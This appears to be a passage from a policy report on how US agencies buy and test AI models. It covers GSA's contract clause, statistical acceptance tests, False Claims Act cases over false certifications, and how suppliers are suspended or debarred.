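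A vendor that identifies a material change making the model more biased, less truthful, less capable or less well guarded must report it within seven calendar days. The report must cover the purpose of the change, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm it found. Because the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, an agency may use a worse model for months before that period begins. A vendor that rarely tests its model will rarely have anything to report. The agency's own tests are the best protection against that, and they are far more useful with a baseline from the first week of the contract.

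A contractor that materially violates the clause must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. Missing this deadline is a second breach, and the agency can usually prove it more easily than a weakness in a model.

Before a vendor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. A vendor that resells another company's model might not control the replacement date. If so, it must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. Zava gives the example of Anthropic's announcement on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. A reseller that took all five business days to pass on the notice would have left its customer 54 days, enough for a 30-day trial if the agency already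 had its test questions ready.

The vendor must also provide a summary of the steps its system recorded while producing an answer, such as which sources it searched. This would help an auditor trace an invented reference. It is weaker evidence of why the model produced particular wording, and GSA acknowledges in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

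An agency can suspend use of a model "at any time", without having to show a performance problem. This is much milder than suspending the company, because it affects only one product and the vendor can still bid for other work. Whether the agency must keep paying during the suspension depends on the rest of the contract.

After a termination for cause, the vendor may have to help pay for decommissioning, which means removing the model and the connections built around it. A cap limits the vendor's contribution to 25% of the order's value. In the deterrence condition, this payment is part of d, the damages on top of a refund. For the $1 million contract in the earlier example, it could add at most $250,000. At a 10% chance of detection, that raises the expected cost of lying by $25,000, against a gain of $400,000.

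### The objections

Companies that build products on other firms' models raised the most difficult objection. Palantir, which sells data platforms to the government, urged GSA to withdraw the proposal. It said that holding a platform provider to the rule for models outside its control was "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia also had concerns about third-party and open models.

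The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, sets out the practical problems in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Large model developers sell on standard terms that they will not negotiate, and they do not sign assurances for individual government contracts. Only the developer knows how it tested the model for bias. Contractors often learn that a model has changed only if the developer publishes release notes, so they cannot promise to warn the government.

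GSA accepted part of this. The final clause requires contractors to use "best efforts" when vetting their AI subcontractors, and they can use the subcontractors' written assurances and a record of their own checks to show compliance. The duties extend only to subcontractors that handle government data, which matches Nvidia's argument that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Contractors also do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to the makers of fully open models, whose code and training data anyone can inspect. That exception does not cover open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights but not the training data.

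The objection is strong where it concerns the inside of a model, but much weaker where it concerns a claim about what the finished product can do. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement itself accepts that a contractor can document its own configuration and sample the outputs. A reseller that has sampled the outputs knows roughly how accurate the product is on the tasks it is sold for. If the reseller hasn't sampled them, it can leave the accuracy figure out of its bid.

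Vendors also disliked the secret tests. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". A badly written question may have no right answer, and a vendor that never sees the questions cannot contest the result. But if the questions are public, a vendor can train its model on them, and the score then shows little about how the model handles new questions. The government could publish the scoring rules and a few dozen sample questions, keep the rest secret, and disclose the failed items whenever it acts on a result. The June draft partly adopted this approach for findings of bias.

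Several critics worried about political misuse. GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the final text, and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah". But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and GSA has not explained what that means. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared officials could use the phrase to reject vendors over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw some room for political abuse, but less than in the drafts.

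That risk grows when a contract combines a vague test with a right to suspend use at any time. An agency could drop a model for its politics and cite a truthfulness score that nobody outside the agency has seen. A numerical pass mark for accuracy would make this harder, because the vendor could check whether the agency had applied it.

GSA rejected some requests outright. The software industry asked for a wider exemption for commercial products, but GSA instead expressly covered office tools. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) asked for a phased timeline, but the final clause took effect three weeks after GSA issued it.

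### How a claim becomes testable

The clause gives agencies a way to test a model but sets no accuracy figure for it to reach. The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI are more helpful because they include an annex where the buyer and supplier record the level of accuracy and how to measure it, and they give the buyer a right to audit. A group of procurement experts updated these clauses in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The clauses are voluntary, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The buyer still has to decide what to write in the annex, and a figure such as "95%" is not enough on its own.

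Suppose a vendor promises that its system sorts 95% of benefit applications correctly, and the agency tests it on 100 applications and requires 95 correct results. A system that is actually 90% accurate would pass only about 6% of the time. But a system that is 95% accurate, as promised, would still fail about 38% of the time.

The honest vendor fails so often because its system makes five errors per 100 cases on average, and five is also the most that the test allows. Slightly bad luck is enough to fail it. If each case is independent, the chance of passing is the chance of five errors or fewer:

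P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), for k from 0 to 5

Here k is the number of errors, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 cases go wrong. The sum is about 0.62. With an error rate of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the sum falls to about 0.06.

| Cases | Correct results needed | Honest 95% system fails | 90% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 38% | 6% |
| 100 | 92 | 6% | 32% |
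| 200 | 186 | 8% | 9% |
| 400 | 372 | 3% | 2% |

Lowering the pass mark to 92 protects the honest vendor, but almost a third of the 90% systems would also pass. Testing more cases makes both mistakes less likely. The typical random error in a measured accuracy rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For a 95% system, it is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.1 with 400. With 400 cases, a pass mark of 93% is far enough from both 90% and 95% to separate them reliably.

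An agency can often save work by testing in stages. It might run 100 cases, accept a system that gets 98 or more right, reject one that gets fewer than 88, and run another 300 only if the result falls in between. It should work out the error rates for the whole procedure in advance, because a second round gives weak systems, as well as good ones, another chance to pass.

The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of the agency's real work and that the vendor has not seen them before. Four hundred applications from one office in one week may share quirks, in which case they provide less information than 400 from across the country.

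Even with 400 test cases, about 3% of honest vendors fail by chance. A failed test is a good reason to retest or withhold payment, but on its own it is a weak reason to exclude a vendor, because punishing honest vendors weakens the incentive to be honest.

Withholding payment is enough to deter an ordinary overclaim. In the earlier example, a refund alone deterred lying once the chance of a sanction reached 40%, and a vendor with a 90% system has a 98% chance of failing the 400-case test. If the contract makes payment depend on passing, an acceptance test can deter lying without whistleblowers, prosecutors or proof that the vendor knew its claim was false.

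### Accurate at what?

A vendor can also pass a fair test and still mislead, because "accurate" has several meanings, and they can differ widely. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This "hallucination rate" ranged from 4% to 59% among the leading models the firm tested in autumn 2026.

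Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first answers 236 (59%) wrongly and the second 16 (4%), and both decline to answer the rest. Both vendors can truthfully advertise 60% accuracy. Among the questions each model answered, accuracy is 72% for the first and 97% for the second.

An official who uses the first model to answer letters about pensions will send out far more false statements than one who uses the second. But a low guessing rate alone does not make a model the better buy, because a model that knew only 100 of the 1,000 answers and declined nearly all the rest would have an excellent guessing rate and be of little use. The agency has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. It could, for example, award one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and subtract three for a wrong answer. In this invented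 example, the first model would then score minus 108 and the second 552.

The contract also needs to name the model version and its settings, including how much computing the model may use on each question. An agency that buys a cheaper setting than the one the vendor tested may get different results. If the contract names the version and settings, either side can check a claim such as "this version, at this setting, scores at least 500 on 1,000 questions drawn at random from last year's pension enquiries".

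### Who can run the tests

Most agencies could not run such a test now. Some had already told GAO that they struggled to find technical staff even to evaluate proposals. Central government has more expertise but has used much of it on security. According to Will, White House officials said in August that the federal government would review closed models, whose weights are not public, for security risks. Such a review would not show a pensions office whether a model states the rules on survivor benefits correctly.

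The government already has some testing capacity to build on. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of the performance, cost and security of American models and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. A central team like that could measure a model's guessing rate once, on behalf of every agency that buys it. It could also write the software that submits questions and scores answers, which is the part that most needs engineers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement proposed a similar approach to contract terms, in which GSA would negotiate directly with the leading developers and put those it accepts on a list for contractors. The list could also include test results for each company's models.

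The agency has to supply the test cases, because only its own staff know the right answers. This is cheap for routine applications. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to settle the correct result for each one, 400 cases take 100 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $6,000, or 0.6% of a $1 million contract. If the agency lacks the staff to do the scoring, an outside tester can do it, but that tester should not also work for the vendor.

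The fraud detector is harder to test. Its vendor said it would catch 95% of fraudulent claims, so only fraudulent claims count towards the test. If one claim in ten is fraudulent, investigators have to work through about 4,000 claims to find 400 frauds. At three hours each, that is 12,000 hours, or more than six years of work for one person. The city in the example would need only about 30 frauds to show the shortfall, because the true rate of 60% is so far below the promised 95%. Investigators could find those 30 among some 300 claims.

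To compare detectors that perform similarly, a city could test them on frauds it has already proved. These cost nothing to find, but its investigators already know how to catch frauds of this kind, and a detector may do much better on them than on frauds nobody has noticed.

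## Triple damages for false certification under the US False Claims Act

An agency can usually withhold payment if its acceptance test exposes a false accuracy claim. If it has already paid, and the vendor knew the claim was false or did not care whether it was true, the US government can sue for three times its loss under the False Claims Act. Congress passed the law during the Civil War to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army.

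As of early December 2026, no known settlement or unsealed lawsuit under the Act concerned an overstated AI capability. The closest precedents are cases in which contractors overstated their cybersecurity.

### What the government has to prove

Suppose an agency pays $10 million for software that sorts benefit applications. The vendor certifies that the software sorts 95% of them correctly, but it sorts only 80% of the agency's files correctly. The government has to prove four things.

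1. Somebody asked for federal money. An invoice is enough, and the money can pass through a state or a contractor first. The Act also covers a company that causes another to submit a false claim. The law firm O’Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns that AI developers can therefore be liable without a government contract of their own, if they sell to contractors and know that government requirements apply.
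2. The claim, or a statement behind it, was false. The vendor's invoices may be accurate in themselves, because they charge the agreed fee. The falsehood is in the certification, the vendor's statement that its product meets a requirement. Silence can count too. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court held that an invoice can be false if it makes specific statements about a service and omits that the supplier broke an important requirement.
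3. The vendor knew, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. In a 2023 case against the supermarket chain SuperValu, the Supreme Court ruled that what matters is what the company itself believed. Its lawyers cannot rescue it later with an interpretation of the rules that nobody there held at the time. Emails and internal test results are therefore central evidence.
4. The falsehood was material to payment. The Court added in Escobar that if the government knows a supplier is breaking a requirement and pays in full anyway, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

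In addition to triple damages, the vendor owes a penalty for each false claim. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised that penalty to between $14,308 and $28,619. Penalties add up when a supplier sends many small bills. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a judgment over kickbacks for pharmacy referrals that included $14.7 million in penalties and $16.3 million in trebled damages. An AI vendor that sends one invoice a month would owe far less in penalties.

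A whistleblower files the case in secret. The government then has 60 days, which courts often extend, to decide whether to take it over. The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not.

### LOGZONE's missing 280 points

LOGZONE, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, provides logistics services to the US Navy. Its contracts required it to protect sensitive information with 110 federal security controls. Under the Defense Department's scoring method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most controls it has not put in place, and the lowest possible score is minus 203.

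LOGZONE reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In 2024 government auditors scored it at minus 170. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144 (Justice Department, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*) to settle allegations about two Navy contracts. No court ruled on whether LOGZONE was liable.

The government had unusually good evidence. Security was scored by a published method, so LOGZONE could not easily dispute what "secure" meant. The company had submitted its own score to a Defense Department database, which created a dated record of the claim. Independent auditors then found a score 280 points lower on a 313-point scale. A gap that large is hard to explain as an honest mistake, although the audit did not directly prove what LOGZONE's managers knew. The government started the case itself, without a whistleblower, according to the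 National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026).

The evidence of knowledge was stronger against MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor that had reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its true score was minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* records that the company paid that amount and accepted responsibility for the facts.

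The government collected $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, according to Data Protection Report (2026). That is less than 1% of the $6.8 billion from all False Claims Act settlements and judgments, but the Justice Department said that cyber-fraud resolutions had more than tripled in each of the past two years.

Some of these cases did not involve a score. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) describes a $13 million settlement by ILC, an aerospace company that allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud firm without proper safeguards and lacked some of the security plans its contracts required. ILC did not admit liability. The whistleblower was its former director of cybersecurity. A former employee also brought the Honeywell case, which concerned a single network (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees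 to Pay Over $2M*, 2026). SC Media describes an older case in which the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne settled two days into the trial.

| Company | Settled | Payment | Who started the case | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Former employee | $2.61 million (29%) |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Government | None |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Former employee | $375,823 (18%) |
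| ILC | November 2026 | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity | $2.35 million (18%) |

Most of these companies had weak protection on their own networks. An AI vendor has more in common with Illumina, whose dispute was about the product itself. Illumina sold the government gene-sequencing machines with software that allegedly had security flaws, and it paid $9.8 million in July 2025, according to Hogan Lovells.

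The government can act before a hacker exploits the weakness. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official has stressed that the cyber cases concern misrepresentations rather than breaches. By the same reasoning, an agency could act on a false accuracy figure before the software wrongly refused anyone a benefit.

A case about asphalt may be an even better guide. In February 2026, two companies paid $30 million over allegations that they had skipped required tests on Ohio road projects for more than a decade and submitted data copied from earlier results. An AI vendor that reports a test it never ran does much the same. The government could prove this more easily than an exaggerated account of a real test, because it would only have to show that no test took place.

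### The same elements applied to AI

Whether the Act works against an AI vendor depends heavily on what the vendor promised:

| Element | "Industry-leading accuracy" | "95% correct on the agreed test" |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | The phrase is too vague to disprove | The agreed test gives 80% |
| Knowledge | Sales staff may have believed it | The vendor's own tests gave 80%, or it ran none |
| Materiality | The agency set no minimum | Payment depended on the result |
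| Loss | There is no promised level to compare with | The agency can compare 95% with 80% |

Even a precise figure is hard to prove false unless the system's test score falls well below it. If a system certified at 95% scores 93% on 400 cases, the vendor can blame chance, but chance would not explain a score of 80% on a fair sample.

A person wrote the certification, which weakens the defence that Fina and Suzor expect from vendors, that nobody knew of the model's faults. A vendor that certified 95% after its own tests showed 80% knew the certification was false. A vendor that certified 95% without running any relevant test would have trouble denying reckless disregard. The defence is stronger when the certification was true at the time and a later update made the model worse. The government would then have to show that the vendor kept sending invoices while it knew, or recklessly ignored,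 that the figure no longer held.

Fina and Suzor also foresee long disputes over training data, model architecture and trade secrets. A narrow claim about accuracy would avoid much of that. The government would mainly need the model version it paid for, the test cases and the vendor's own results. If the vendor has deleted that version, saved outputs from the agency's tests would be the next best evidence.

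Materiality is the greater danger. An agency that buys a new technology accepts that it will make some mistakes, and Fina and Suzor point out that a vendor can use this to argue that the errors did not matter. A contract that sets a minimum accuracy and ties payment to it would counter that argument, but the agency can still undermine its own case by continuing to pay after it finds a shortfall. If the contract requires 95% accuracy and staff measure 80% in March but approve every invoice until December, the vendor can cite nine months of payments as evidence that the shortfall did not matter to the agency.

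An agency that uses its testing rights, finds a shortfall and does nothing may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that never tested. The agency may be unable to switch off software that thousands of people depend on for their benefits, but it can still object in writing, withhold part of the fee and set a deadline for repairs, so that continued payment does not look like acceptance.

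GSA's standard clause for language models requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, so an agency that wants to rely on the Act should specify an accuracy figure in its order.

Contractors that use AI could face the same kind of liability. If the consultancy in the bus-safety example submitted only its report and an invoice, the government would have to argue that the firm had implied its references were real. But if a partner had certified that staff looked up all 120 references, any of the 11 invented ones would be strong evidence that the certification was false. The government would still have to prove at least reckless disregard for the truth, and the damages might be small if the rest of the report was useful.

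### Two measures of loss on a $10 million contract

Triple damages depend on how the loss is measured. In United States v. Bornstein (1976), a case about falsely marked electron tubes, the Supreme Court measured it by comparing the value of the goods as promised with their value as delivered.

If the agency runs 100,000 benefit applications through the software over the life of the contract, a 95% accurate system would get 5,000 wrong, and the 80% accurate system would get 20,000 wrong. If each error costs $200 to correct, the 15,000 extra errors make the weaker system worth $3 million less, and triple damages are $9 million.

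The government would prefer to count the whole price as its loss. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in 2009 in a case against Lithium Power Technologies, which had used false statements to win research grants. The agency could argue that it would never have bought an 80% system, and that the software is worthless because staff have to recheck every application to find the errors. If that argument succeeded, the loss would be $10 million and triple damages would be $30 million.

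To see how much each measure deters, assume that the vendor gains $4 million by lying, the same 40% of the price as in the first section's example, and that it sends 24 invoices:

| | Difference in value | Full price |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $3 million | $10 million |
| Three times the loss | $9 million | $30 million |
| Minimum penalties on 24 invoices | $0.34 million | $0.34 million |
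| Total | $9.34 million | $30.34 million |
| Chance of sanction needed to offset the gain | 43% | 13% |
| The same, if the vendor settles for twice the loss | 67% | 20% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because most defendants who pay do so by settling. Settlements are often about twice the loss, and Gibson Dunn notes that the Justice Department has traditionally not sought penalties in them.

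The vendor has a strong argument for the smaller measure because its software sorted 80,000 applications correctly. In 2010 another appeals court ruled in a case against the contractor SAIC that a jury must consider the value of the services the government received. The full price is a more plausible measure when the product does not work at all, or when its errors are so hard to find that nobody can rely on any of its output. Damages under either measure would be small if the contract price were $1.

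### Why no AI case has surfaced

O'Melveny noted in March 2026 that the federal government had already acted against companies for overstating their AI, but not under the False Claims Act. It cited actions by the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gibson Dunn's survey of notable False Claims Act settlements in the first half of 2026 includes none over AI capability.

Federal AI contracts grew sharply in 2023, and whistleblower cases can take years to resolve, so a suit over one of these contracts could easily still be under seal. The whistleblower suit against Illumina was filed in September 2023 and settled almost two years later. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, settled a cybersecurity case in December 2025 that a whistleblower had filed in 2022, according to the Justice Department (2025). The case against Aerojet took seven years.

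But secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, because AI has no equivalent of the 110 security controls. The law firm O'Melveny describes federal guidance on AI risk as high-level, with few specifics on compliance. It thinks this could encourage lawsuits, because whistleblowers can propose their own standards. There may be more suits, but a vague standard also makes it harder to prove that a vendor knowingly broke it.

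Health care may produce an AI case sooner. O'Melveny expects scrutiny of software that prompts doctors to add diagnoses, which can increase payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Investigators can compare the billed diagnosis with the patient's records without measuring the software's overall accuracy. But such a case would be about false bills and might reveal little about how courts would treat a false capability claim.

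### Evidence that whistleblower suits deter fraud

Whistleblower suits accounted for $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2025, according to Steptoe. The government has not collected the full $6.8 billion. The total includes a $1.6 billion judgment that the drug company Janssen has appealed, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Large recoveries are poor evidence of deterrence, because they could mean that fraud is common.

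The best direct evidence comes from Medicare. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined successful whistleblower suits over several types of overbilling. The study compared spending on the disputed types of care with spending on a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the suits. It found that suits that settled for $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion, about ten times as much.

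This large effect may not carry over to AI. The study covered successful suits, which probably deter more than the average case. Medicare also pays for the same procedures again and again, so one lawsuit can change how thousands of providers bill. AI contracts are fewer and more varied, and a chatbot vendor may learn little from a case about fraud detectors.

False claims about an AI model's accuracy would also have to be detected differently. According to Gibson Dunn, the Justice Department attributes more than 45% of whistleblower suits since fiscal year 2024 to "data miners", who search public data for signs of fraud. Payment records can show that a clinic billed for 30 hours of treatment in a day, but they don't show how accurate a model is, so the government would depend on its own tests or on the vendor's employees to find out.

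An engineer who knows the true figure has a strong reason to come forward on a big contract. If the vendor in the example settled for $6 million and the government took over the case, the engineer would receive $900,000 to $1.5 million. On a $500,000 contract with the same proportional loss, the settlement would be $300,000 and the reward would be $45,000 to $75,000. Few engineers would risk their careers and wait several years for that. Small contracts therefore need audits, such as the one that caught LOGZONE.

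The Act's whistleblower provisions face a constitutional challenge. A federal judge in Florida ruled that private people who sue on the government's behalf exercise powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers. An appeals court reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026, but left two other constitutional arguments for the judge to consider. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) expects the issue to reach the Supreme Court. The Justice Department has also encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). Dismissing weak suits could help deterrence by sparing honest firms, but losing the whistleblower provisions would sharply reduce the chance of detecting faults, especially those that only insiders can see.

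### Political use of the Act

A serious objection to using the Act against AI vendors is that officials can also use it against companies whose policies they dislike. Gibson Dunn writes that the Trump administration is using it to pursue "its policy and political goals". In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay about $17 million over its diversity programmes while denying liability. Deloitte then settled for $21.5 million (Law360, *Deloitte Strikes $21.5M Deal With Feds Over DEI Policies*). In November Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $29.5 million over a bonus programme that allegedly discriminated against white workers (Miller, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5M to resolve racial bias claims*).

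The government argues that a contractor makes a false claim if it promises to obey anti-discrimination law and then favours some employees by race or sex. Similarly, if a vendor certified that its AI model was politically neutral, officials who disliked the model's answers could call the certification false and threaten triple damages. A cautious vendor might decline to bid, or adjust its model to suit whoever was in power.

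The Justice Department replies that it needs an actual violation of the law. Brenna Jenny, the official responsible for these cases, said in February that the department does not investigate companies merely for having diversity programmes. Private whistleblowers also started the Deloitte and Lockheed cases, as Hinckley Allen lawyers point out in Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role*.

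This reply is only partly convincing. Whistleblowers respond to the government's announced priorities, and the government chooses which of their suits to support. Courts can reject a politically motivated legal theory, but IBM, Deloitte and Lockheed all settled, so no judge ruled on the government's claims against them. A contractor that fights a case risks triple damages and possibly its eligibility for future contracts, so even an innocent firm has a reason to settle.

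As with GSA's tests, a numerical standard is harder to abuse. LOGZONE could have disputed its score of minus 170 control by control, but a vendor accused of ideological bias has no comparable way to defend itself. Agencies that want triple damages to be available for exaggerated AI claims should therefore ask vendors to certify measured performance, not political neutrality.

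## How a supplier is excluded from government contracts

A vendor that pays triple damages for a false accuracy claim can bid for another federal contract the next day unless an agency excludes it in a separate proceeding. Each US agency that excludes suppliers has a suspending and debarring official, who follows Subpart 9.4 of the federal purchasing rules (*Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility*).

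### From referral to decision

Most cases begin when a contracting officer, an inspector general or a prosecutor refers a supplier to this official. If several agencies have an interest, they choose one to lead, because one agency's decision normally applies to the whole executive branch.

The official may first ask the supplier to explain itself in a pre-notice letter, which does not exclude the supplier. The government formally recognised these letters in a rule that took effect on 17 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

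Formal debarment starts with a notice that states the conduct and the legal cause. The supplier then immediately becomes ineligible for new federal contracts, before it has had a chance to reply. *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) kept this immediate effect, partly because officials can send a pre-notice letter instead.

The supplier has 30 days to answer. It must give specific facts that contradict the notice, because a general denial is not enough, and it must list its affiliates and any related court cases. If it raises a genuine dispute about important facts that no court has already settled, it can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses.

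If the facts are not in dispute, the official should decide within 45 days after the time for replies ends. A supplier that wins its case can therefore be excluded for 75 days. If it normally earns $1 million a year in profit from new federal work, the exclusion could cost it about $205,000.

Suspension is faster than debarment and needs less proof. The official must have "adequate evidence" of a cause and a need to act immediately. An indictment counts as adequate evidence. A suspension generally has to end after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, unless the Justice Department asks for more time (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting*).

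The low standard of proof carries risks for innocent firms. The Small Business Administration suspended ATI Government Solutions, a technology contractor, in October 2025 over an alleged scheme to pass contract work through to other firms. Kovar (2026) reports in *Solution Provider Accuses SBA, Administrator Kelly Loeffler, Of ‘Brazen Abuse’* that ATI sued a year later, alleging that the agency had relied on an activist's "obviously edited video" and had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in business.

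### Present responsibility

Once the agency has established a cause for debarment, the supplier must show that it is "presently responsible", meaning fit to do business with now.

Subpart 9.4 lists factors for the official to consider, including whether the supplier had good controls before the misconduct, reported it, cooperated, repaid the money, disciplined those responsible and has had enough time to fix the problem. The official also looks at how often the misconduct happened and whether managers tolerated it.

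Deloitte's refund and apology for its Australian report would have counted in its favour. The invented citations in a Canadian report would have made it harder to present the Australian case as isolated, though a separate Deloitte firm wrote the Canadian report.

An AI vendor can become responsible again without improving its product. If it advertised 95% accuracy for a system that is 80% accurate, it can withdraw the figure, remove the managers who approved it, and have an outside tester check future claims. It may then sell the same system to any agency that wants it, as long as it describes the system as 80% accurate.

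The length of a debarment should match the seriousness of the cause. The usual limit is three years, including any time the supplier has already spent suspended. The official can extend the debarment to protect the government, but not solely on the facts that led to the original decision. The supplier can ask for a shorter term if, for example, it has new owners.

### What exclusion stops

Within three working days, the agency enters the supplier in the System for Award Management, a public database that contracting officers must check before awarding a contract. The entry gives the supplier's name, the cause of the exclusion and its end date.

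Debarment covers every division of the company unless the decision is narrower. It covers affiliates only if the federal official names them and gives them a chance to respond. A new company with much the same managers or owners as a debarred one can count as an affiliate, so an official could extend the debarment of a failed AI startup to its founders' next company. The official can also debar managers who took part in the misconduct or had reason to know of it.

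Existing contracts can continue unless the agency head decides otherwise, but the agency may not add work to them, extend them or use options to renew them. An agency with a one-year chatbot subscription and four yearly options could therefore keep the chatbot only until the current year ended. The agency head can waive these limits in writing for a "compelling reason".

Excluded AI vendors may also be able to supply the government indirectly, through subcontracts. A federal contractor normally may not give an excluded firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. A contractor could therefore build an excluded vendor's standard chatbot into its own service, unless the contract required the agency's consent to the subcontract.

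### Grounds that could cover AI

| Ground for debarment | AI example | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or civil judgment for fraud or false statements | A court finds that a vendor invented its test results | The court's decision |
| Serious breach of contract | A consultancy repeatedly delivers reports with invented sources | Wilful failure to perform, or a history of poor performance |
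| Failure to disclose | A director learns that a certified accuracy figure was fraudulent and keeps quiet | That the director knew of credible evidence of fraud, a False Claims Act violation or a significant overpayment |
| Any other serious or compelling cause | A vendor recklessly claims 95% accuracy, but nobody sues | That the conduct makes the vendor unfit to deal with now |

For all but the first ground, the agency must show that the facts are more likely than not.

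A False Claims Act settlement may not satisfy the first ground. The rules count a court settlement as a civil judgment if it creates liability for the wrongdoing, but many companies settle without a finding of liability, as LOGZONE did over its cybersecurity score. The official could still use the underlying evidence, such as the audit of LOGZONE, under another ground.

The rules treat some false product claims more strictly than others. An agency can debar a supplier without a conviction for deliberately putting a false "Made in America" label on a product. A false certification about compliance with arms control treaties brings a debarment of at least two years. No similar ground specifically covers false claims about performance, so without a court decision, an agency would probably have to use the general ground to debar a supplier for exaggerating what its AI can do.

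One report with invented references would be weak grounds for debarment. It might show poor performance, but a firm that apologised, repaid the fee and began checking its references could argue that the government no longer needed protection. The grounds would be stronger if the firm had signed a false statement that its staff had checked every source, or had ignored an earlier warning.

Suspension is easier because it requires only that an agency suspect a supplier of forgery or false statements and have adequate evidence. A factual finding by another federal body counts as adequate evidence. The appeals board's finding that Venergy had submitted manipulated financial documents might therefore support a suspension, even though the board did not establish who altered them. A legal expert quoted by Robles called the government "fully unprepared" for AI-driven procurement fraud.

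### Why an agency cannot quietly blacklist a firm

A contracting officer who distrusts a vendor may want to reject all its bids without doing the paperwork for debarment. US courts call this de facto debarment and treat it as unlawful because it denies the firm notice of the accusation and a chance to respond. In Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense (1980), a federal appeals court ruled for a company that had lost military milk contracts after officials questioned its integrity without telling it.

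Contracting officers can still act on what they know by giving a vendor a low score for past performance, declining to renew its contract, or finding it not responsible for a particular award. The legal risk grows when officials repeatedly reject the same firm for the same alleged dishonesty.

Public pressure can also make a formal decision look prejudged. The lawyer David Robbins said in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) that a case "gets complicated when the president weighs in" with an apparent conclusion.

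### The rewrite of the purchasing rules

In 2025 the Trump administration began to rewrite the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. In *Suspension And Debarment* (2025), Robbins and Nguyen, both former debarring officials, found no major changes to the exclusion rules in the new model text. They were more concerned about Subpart 9.1, which governs the check before each award. Under the new text, a contracting officer must find a supplier not responsible unless there is a clear indication that the supplier is responsible. They warn that this raises the risk of de facto debarment.

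The old text already said much the same, so the change may make little practical difference. But the new text gives an agency a simple way to question an AI vendor, which may have to explain a doubtful accuracy claim before winning the contract.

Almost all agencies adopted the model text through temporary deviations without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Defense Department has used the new Part 9 since 17 February 2026 (DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*, 2026). The government published a formal proposal for Part 9 on 18 September and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final rule.

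### How often the US excludes suppliers

In November 2025 the latest official figures were still those for fiscal year 2023, in the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress*:

| Action | Can the supplier win new contracts? | Number in fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-notice letter | Yes | 97 |
| Suspension | No | 423 |
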